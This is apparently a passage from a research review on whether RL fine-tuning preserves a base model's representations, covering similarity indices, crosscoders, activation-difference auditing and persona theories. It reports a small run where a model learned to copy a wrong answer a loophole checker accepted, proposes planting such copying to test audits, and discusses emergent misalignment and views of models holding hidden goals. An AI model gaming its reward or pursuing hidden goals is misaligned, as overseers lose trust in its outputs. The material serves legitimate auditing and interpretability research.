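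Runwal and colleagues could test this with little extra work, because they already have each checkpoint's answers to 200 MATH500 problems. They could run the same problems through both checkpoints and compare the hidden states separately for problems that went from wrong to right and for problems that stayed the same. The two subsets would need to be equal in size and similar in content, for the reasons above.

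### Comparing each input with itself

CKA does not measure how far each input's hidden state has moved. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Shaheen Nabi measured this movement, called drift, between Qwen3-0.6B and a publicly available version of it trained with GRPO on GSM8K. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Nabi used the hidden state at the last token of each of 400 prompts, half of them maths problems and half factual questions of similar length.

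Drift was 0.013 at layer 1 and 0.511 at layer 28, the final layer. Nabi also compared the direction that separates maths prompts from factual ones in each model, computed as the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. The cosine between the directions before and after GRPO averaged 0.45 across layers, with a minimum of 0.17. But a probe fitted separately to each model distinguished the two groups almost perfectly.

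Drift can rise while CKA stays at 1, for example when the same vector is added to every hidden state. Such a shift can't fully explain the change here, because it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's and so would have left the separating direction unchanged. Rotating the hidden states would change both drift and the separating direction but still leave CKA at 1. Nabi left the CKA comparison to future work, so nobody knows how much this change would have affected CKA.

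What the drift means for behaviour is also unclear. A classifier that looked only at the words in the prompts could tell maths problems from trivia questions 96% of the time, so the probes' success after GRPO is weak evidence of finer abilities. Nabi did not test whether a probe carried over from the base model, using the old direction, would still separate the prompts in the new model.

The paper also includes no causal test. It compares the models only before and after training, so it can't show when the change happened. Someone else trained the GRPO checkpoint with unknown settings, so the large drift may not be typical of GRPO.

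### Features that only one model has

Crosscoders, the sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once, look for individual features that have appeared or vanished. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layer of Qwen models and their versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Half the training text was reasoning traces and half was general text. For each feature they computed

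$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the length of the feature's vector in the base model and $b$ its length in the distilled one. A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the distilled model.

Most features were near 0.5, and the number of features fell rapidly towards either end. The features most specific to the distilled models included one for expressions of doubt about the model's reasoning, often marked by the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation.

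Baek and Tegmark ran two causal tests. In the first, they switched off features that were stronger in the distilled model and fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". This sharply lowered the distilled model's score for those words and left the base model's almost unchanged. Part of this difference follows from the choice of features, because switching off a feature removes less from the base model if its vector is shorter there. The second test, which avoids this problem, added single feature vectors to the distilled model's activations. One made the model reason at great length about "What is 5-1?", and another made it reach its answers sooner.

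Chan and colleagues used one of the distilled models, the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and their heatmaps show that CKA fell after distillation. This means two models can share most of their features even when the whole-layer score has dropped. But the distilled models learned by SFT from another model's reasoning, so the result doesn't show which features RL adds.

The design of the crosscoder can also affect how many features appear to be shared. Ordinary crosscoders are poorly suited to finding features that only one model has, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a modified version that reserves some features for one model only. When applied to a Qwen and a Llama model, this version found a feature specific to Qwen that controls censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives. An ordinary crosscoder that finds almost nothing new in an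 RL-trained model may have missed a similar feature.

### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The simplest method was surprisingly informative on models with known changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes from original models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave dangerous financial or medical advice, one had a preference for cats, and others hid a secret word.

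Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two hidden states at the middle layer over all samples. They then translated the average difference into words the model associates with it, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the altered model inserted recipes into its answers.

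To measure how much the activation differences revealed, researchers gave the results to an AI agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified at least the broad aim for 91% of the models, asking each at most five questions. The best agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

When all the rows come from one token position, the centring step in CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes removes this average difference. These indices would therefore not detect the shift that revealed the training to the agent.

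Minder and colleagues tested whether the models use this vector by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along it with the original model's. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning text. The Qwen and Llama models became slightly better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting. In a Gemma model, the replacement made predictions of ordinary text slightly worse, about as much as replacing the activation along an unrelated direction did.

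The traces depend on narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, the agent could no longer identify the aim of the training. Broad training that produces a chat assistant left few or no traces. None of the 33 models was trained with RLVR. RL on maths alone is fairly narrow, so it might leave a readable average difference, but this needs testing.

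### A small RL run with a loophole in the reward

In a small 2026 experiment, GRPO training on arithmetic raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 69% to 84% with greedy decoding. Training changed the weights by about 0.03%, the same relative size as in *PRISM*, but when both models processed the same correct solutions, their last-layer hidden states differed by about 25%. Adding random noise of the same size to the weights moved the deep layers' hidden states only about a hundredth as far, so weight changes of the same size can have very different effects depending on their direction. In the early and middle layers, a single direction accounted for 40% to 50% of the activation change.

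In a second run, the checker also accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt mentioned as the result of an earlier attempt. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and copied that answer every time. A linear probe on the hidden states of the written answers separated copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but on the last token of the prompt it did little better than chance. A similarity score computed only on prompts could therefore easily miss this difference. Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt worked even better than the probe.

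The experimenter used one tiny model and one random seed, computed no CKA, and did not intervene on the activations. The before-and-after comparison covered only the run without the loophole. But the loophole causes a behavioural change whose size is easy to measure, which a test of the similarity indices needs.

### A test with a planted change

One way to run the grouped test that *ReSi* describes is to have one group of models learn only to solve problems and the other also learn to copy wrong answers from the prompt. An index detects the copying only if models from different groups score lower than two harmless runs do. The following design would need about 30 short RL runs:

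1. Pick a small checkpoint that sometimes copies a suggested answer. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, and in the loophole experiment copying did not appear until the prompts encouraged it.
2. Build a set of maths prompts and add a wrong hint to a tenth of them. The ordinary prompts keep the training from being too narrow, which would leave unrealistically strong traces.
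3. Train five harmless models with GRPO. Reward only correct answers, and change nothing between runs except the random seed.
4. Train planted models on the same prompts, with the same learning rate and number of steps, but let the checker sometimes accept the hint. Adjust how often it does so until models copy on about 5%, 20%, 50% and 90% of new prompts with hints. Train five models at each level. The middle levels may take some tuning, since copying took over within a few steps in the loophole experiment.
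5. Train five more models with a harmless change that affects the style of every answer, such as a reward for putting the final result in a box.
6. Run several thousand texts through all the models. Include web text, maths prompts with and without hints, and fixed answers written by both harmless and planted models.
7. At a few layers chosen in advance, compute debiased CKA, SVCCA, Procrustes and k-NN overlap for every pair of models. Add forward KL and the size of the average activation difference for comparison.

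For each index and each level of copying, the fall is

$$\Delta = \bar s_{HH} - \bar s_{HP}$$

Here $\bar s_{HH}$ is the average similarity over the ten pairs of harmless models, and $\bar s_{HP}$ is the average over the 25 pairs with one harmless and one planted model. For distances such as Procrustes, the sign is reversed. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in several of them, so the fair check is to shuffle the labels of the ten models. There are 252 ways to divide them into two groups of five. If the true division gives the largest fall, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%.

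Suppose the harmless models score 0.9990 against one another, with a spread of 0.0001. An average score of 0.9985 between harmless and planted models would then be a clear detection, even though it would look like a flat line at 1 on a plot. If the average were 0.9990, the comparison would have failed to detect the planted models.

The main result for each index would be the lowest rate of copying it detects. If forward KL detected copying in a model that copied on 5% of the hinted prompts, but CKA detected it only at 90%, a model could have a CKA of 0.999 after RL and still behave very differently. If CKA also detected copying at 5%, a score no lower than the harmless baseline would be much better evidence that little had changed. The models trained to use boxes test whether an index is specific to copying. An index that falls further for them than for the models that copy is responding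 mainly to style, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that RL changes style a lot.

Copying a hint is easy to catch by reading the answers, so the similarity scores on texts without hints would be the most useful. An auditor of a new model does not know which prompts bring out an unwanted behaviour, but a drop in similarity on ordinary text would show, before anyone found those prompts, that something had changed.

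## Does preserved geometry mean that the base model survives reinforcement learning?

Some readers take the near-perfect similarity scores to mean that the base model is still there after RL, and that training has only added something that steers it. The studies come close to the same conclusion. Runwal and colleagues write that RL makes its gains "through modifications within this established structure". Chan and colleagues describe RLVR as refining how a model chooses its path without overwriting its pretrained knowledge.

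The "established structure" in *PRISM* comes from mid-training, which changed the pretrained model substantially. Even if RL preserved that structure perfectly, the surviving model would be the mid-trained checkpoint, not the pretrained model.

The answer also depends on which part of the base model has to survive. A base model has a way of encoding text, a set of abilities, and dispositions, which are tendencies to write one thing rather than another in a given situation. CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes compare only the encoding, so a model could keep its encoding and still lose old dispositions or gain new ones.

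### The mask picture

A popular drawing expresses the idea that the base model stays intact under a trained surface. It shows two shoggoths, monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. One is the base version of GPT-3, and the other is the same creature after RL from human feedback, holding up a tiny smiley-face mask. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training with human feedback, a user called TetraspaceWest drew it in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's launch.

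According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a base model can play many characters because predicting a text includes predicting what the people in it would say. Post-training then teaches the model to play one character in particular, a helpful AI assistant.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this into a general account of AI assistants and describes several views of what underlies the Assistant character. On the "shoggoth" view, the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the Assistant it simulates. On an intermediate "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and the choice can serve a goal that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right.

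Researchers have evidence that much of the pretrained model remains in use. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version. The direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Post-trained models also tend to write like base models when the input has no chat formatting. For example, when given only the text "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a code notebook.

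Others expect RL to erode this structure as it scales up. In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter defends the account in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which RL eventually uses more computing power than pretraining. The commenter argues that the distinction between the Assistant and the model then breaks down, because RL has changed both and made the model quite different from a text predictor.

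*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a short forum post, makes the related argument that a small amount of RL may look like choosing among existing characters, but a large amount favours whatever earns reward, whether or not any human-like character would do it. Its main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become harder to read under strong RL pressure. The post does not measure how much RL it would take for the second effect to begin.

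### Can a base model reason if something tells it when?

The best evidence that the base model survives comes from an attempt to rebuild reasoning models from their base models, not from similarity scores. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports this experiment on nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, were trained with RL directly from a base model. Four others were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had supervised training on reasoning examples followed by RL.

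For each pair, the method had three steps:

1. Collect reasoning text from the trained model and average its hidden states within each sentence. Fit a very small sparse autoencoder that sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 types, according to what each does in the reasoning.
2. For each type, find a vector that makes the base model more likely to write what the trained model would write. Add it to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through the layers. Train the vectors only at positions where the two models would choose different tokens.
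3. Generate an answer with both models running side by side. Where they agree on the next token, write it. Where they disagree, use the trained model's hidden state to identify the type, add the matching vector to the base model, and let the base model choose the token.

The measure of success for this hybrid is the share of the accuracy gap that it closes:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}$$

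The table gives the results on MATH500.

| Base model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
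| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Supervised, then RL (QwQ) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Over this test and two other sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the RL models. The abstract gives 11% for the distilled models, but that figure includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled pairs alone average about 8%.

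The three models built on Qwen2.5-32B make the fairest comparison, since they share a base model and reach similar final scores. Averaged over the three tests, the hybrid recovered about 68% of the gap for the RL model and about 20% for each of the other two.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation changes the skills themselves. To check that the vectors mattered, they disabled parts of the method on the 1.5B and 32B RL pairs. Choosing the sentence type at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

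This experiment is better evidence than a CKA of 0.999 that abilities survive, because it intervenes on the base model and measures what the model can then do.

However, the hybrid depends on the trained model at every token. Venhoff and colleagues emphasise that they steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the RL pairs, but those are all the tokens on which the two models disagreed. If steering always produced the trained model's choice on those tokens, the hybrid would write exactly the trained model's answer, however much RL had changed the model's internals. The low percentage therefore mostly shows that the models seldom disagree.

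The hybrid's steering carries little information. Each choice among 15 vectors provides less than four bits, plus a strength set by a small network. That is enough to pick between a few plausible next words but far too little to spell out a solution, so the base model must have been supplying much of the reasoning. The timing came entirely from the trained model, so the experiment doesn't show that timing is simple to learn or that RL made only a small change to teach it.

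The low scores for distilled models are harder to interpret because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their method may have failed to find good vectors for those pairs. If the result holds, the claim that the base model survives RL applies less widely, since QwQ-32B also had RL and its hybrid did no better than the distilled ones. A reasoning model that went through supervised training before RL may have kept much less of its pretrained way of reasoning, even if RL changed little.

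### Suppressed, removed or new

Suppose a base model tends to continue any document the way it began, including one with dangerous instructions, and no longer does so after post-training. Training may have suppressed the tendency, making the continuation improbable but leaving the knowledge in place. It may instead have removed the knowledge, or created a new tendency to change the subject that overrides the old one.

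All three are compatible with a CKA near 1, because each can depend on things CKA doesn't capture: low-variance directions, the final output weights, or prompts outside the test set.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves like the model in this example. Marks and colleagues gave it the opening of a set of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting, and it changed the subject every time. We can't tell from the output alone which of the three changes training made.

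Features that exist only after post-training seem to be rare. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which such features made up less than 1% of the total. But these features often concern refusal, false information, or questions about the model's own emotions, so a change to 1% of the features can include much of what makes an assistant behave differently from its base model. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

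One of their experiments shows a disposition that did change. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide the model's task, with heads for a dice probability problem and tails for helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 variants with different tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

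The model was continuing the user's words. If it took on the Assistant's character only for the Assistant's turns, the base model's even odds should have returned. A defender of the operating-system view can reply that the Assistant's traits have spread to the other characters. Either way, the base model's neutral prediction did not survive in this setting. We can't attribute the change to RL from this experiment, because Claude's post-training combines several methods.

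### From small open models to large ones

The studies discussed so far, including those from 2026, use CKA, Procrustes or k-NN overlap to compare models before and after RL only at sizes of about 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and none follows one long RL run through its checkpoints. Venhoff and colleagues study models of up to 32 billion parameters but report no similarity scores.

The training runs were often modest too, as in *PRISM*. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on the same maths questions with GRPO and with SFT. GRPO changed the weights and output probabilities much less than SFT did, and they concluded that it amplifies existing abilities. But GRPO improved the model only slightly on MATH500 and made it slightly worse on GSM8K, so this run is poor evidence about what RL does when it improves a model a lot.

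Their learning rate for GRPO was also about 50 times lower than for SFT, which they acknowledge as a confound. They tried raising it, but training stayed unstable and the model ended up worse than its starting checkpoint. A small learning rate may be a practical requirement of RL at this scale. Better training methods could allow a larger one, and then we could no longer safely expect high similarity.

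Two existing results hint that larger models or longer runs would differ. First, the axes of the ProRL model drifted more, although the kind of text may explain part of this. Second, in the MATH500 results of Venhoff and colleagues, the accuracy that the hybrid failed to recover for the RL models rose from 0.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.4, 11.9 and 14.0 points in the larger models. RL also improved the larger models more, so they may have learned something that the base model lacked. It is equally possible that 15 vectors are too crude for the harder problems that larger models can solve. On the easier GSM8K problems, the unrecovered part was smallest in the largest model.

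RL can create abilities from nothing. Some game-playing networks started from random weights and reached superhuman play at chess and Go without seeing human games. For language models, Marks and colleagues cite results on both sides. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models seemed to acquire new abilities when trained on hard chess puzzles.

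Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in post-training would generally make models less similar to their base. They add that their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

### Experiments that could separate the two views

After a short RL run, both views predict a CKA near 1, so a high score can't distinguish them. They differ on what happens to abilities and dispositions as RL continues. The best test would be to compare checkpoints from one long RL run that started from a pretrained model.

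| Test at each checkpoint | If the base model survives | If RL erodes it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue ordinary documents without chat formatting | Output probabilities stay close to the base model's | They move further away as RL continues |
| Play a wide range of assigned characters | The range stays about as wide as before RL | The characters become more alike |
| Steer the base model as Venhoff and colleagues did | The hybrid recovers a steady share of the gain | The share falls |
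| Retrain briefly on a disposition that has disappeared | It returns quickly | It takes as long to learn as it would from scratch |

Stating such predictions in advance would answer a complaint in the LessWrong discussion. Marks and colleagues cite emergent misalignment as evidence for their account. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can become malicious in general. A commenter objected that the opposite result would have fitted equally well, because most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. The reply was that the training examples looked deliberate, and that other results are harder to explain both ways. For instance, models trained to use outdated bird names began to answer as if they lived in the 19th century.

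*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* provides a possible measure for the second test by comparing how models respond with and without an assigned character. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models with no assigned character gave answers close to the top of the rating scale, unlike the original models playing toxic characters. The paper interprets this as damage to the model's ability to simulate characters, not a switch to a nastier one. Training on secure code did much less damage. The paper used supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether long RL has a similar effect.

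The retraining test distinguishes suppression from removal, but it needs a control. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model to have a harmless habit, such as ending every letter with a particular proverb, and leave a second copy without it. Both copies would go through the same RL run, with a small penalty for using the proverb, until neither wrote it. Both would then train on the same few letters that end with the proverb. If the first copy picked up the habit in far fewer steps than the second, RL had only suppressed it. If they took equally long, RL had probably removed it, and comparing the first copy before and after RL with CKA would show whether the score reflected the loss.
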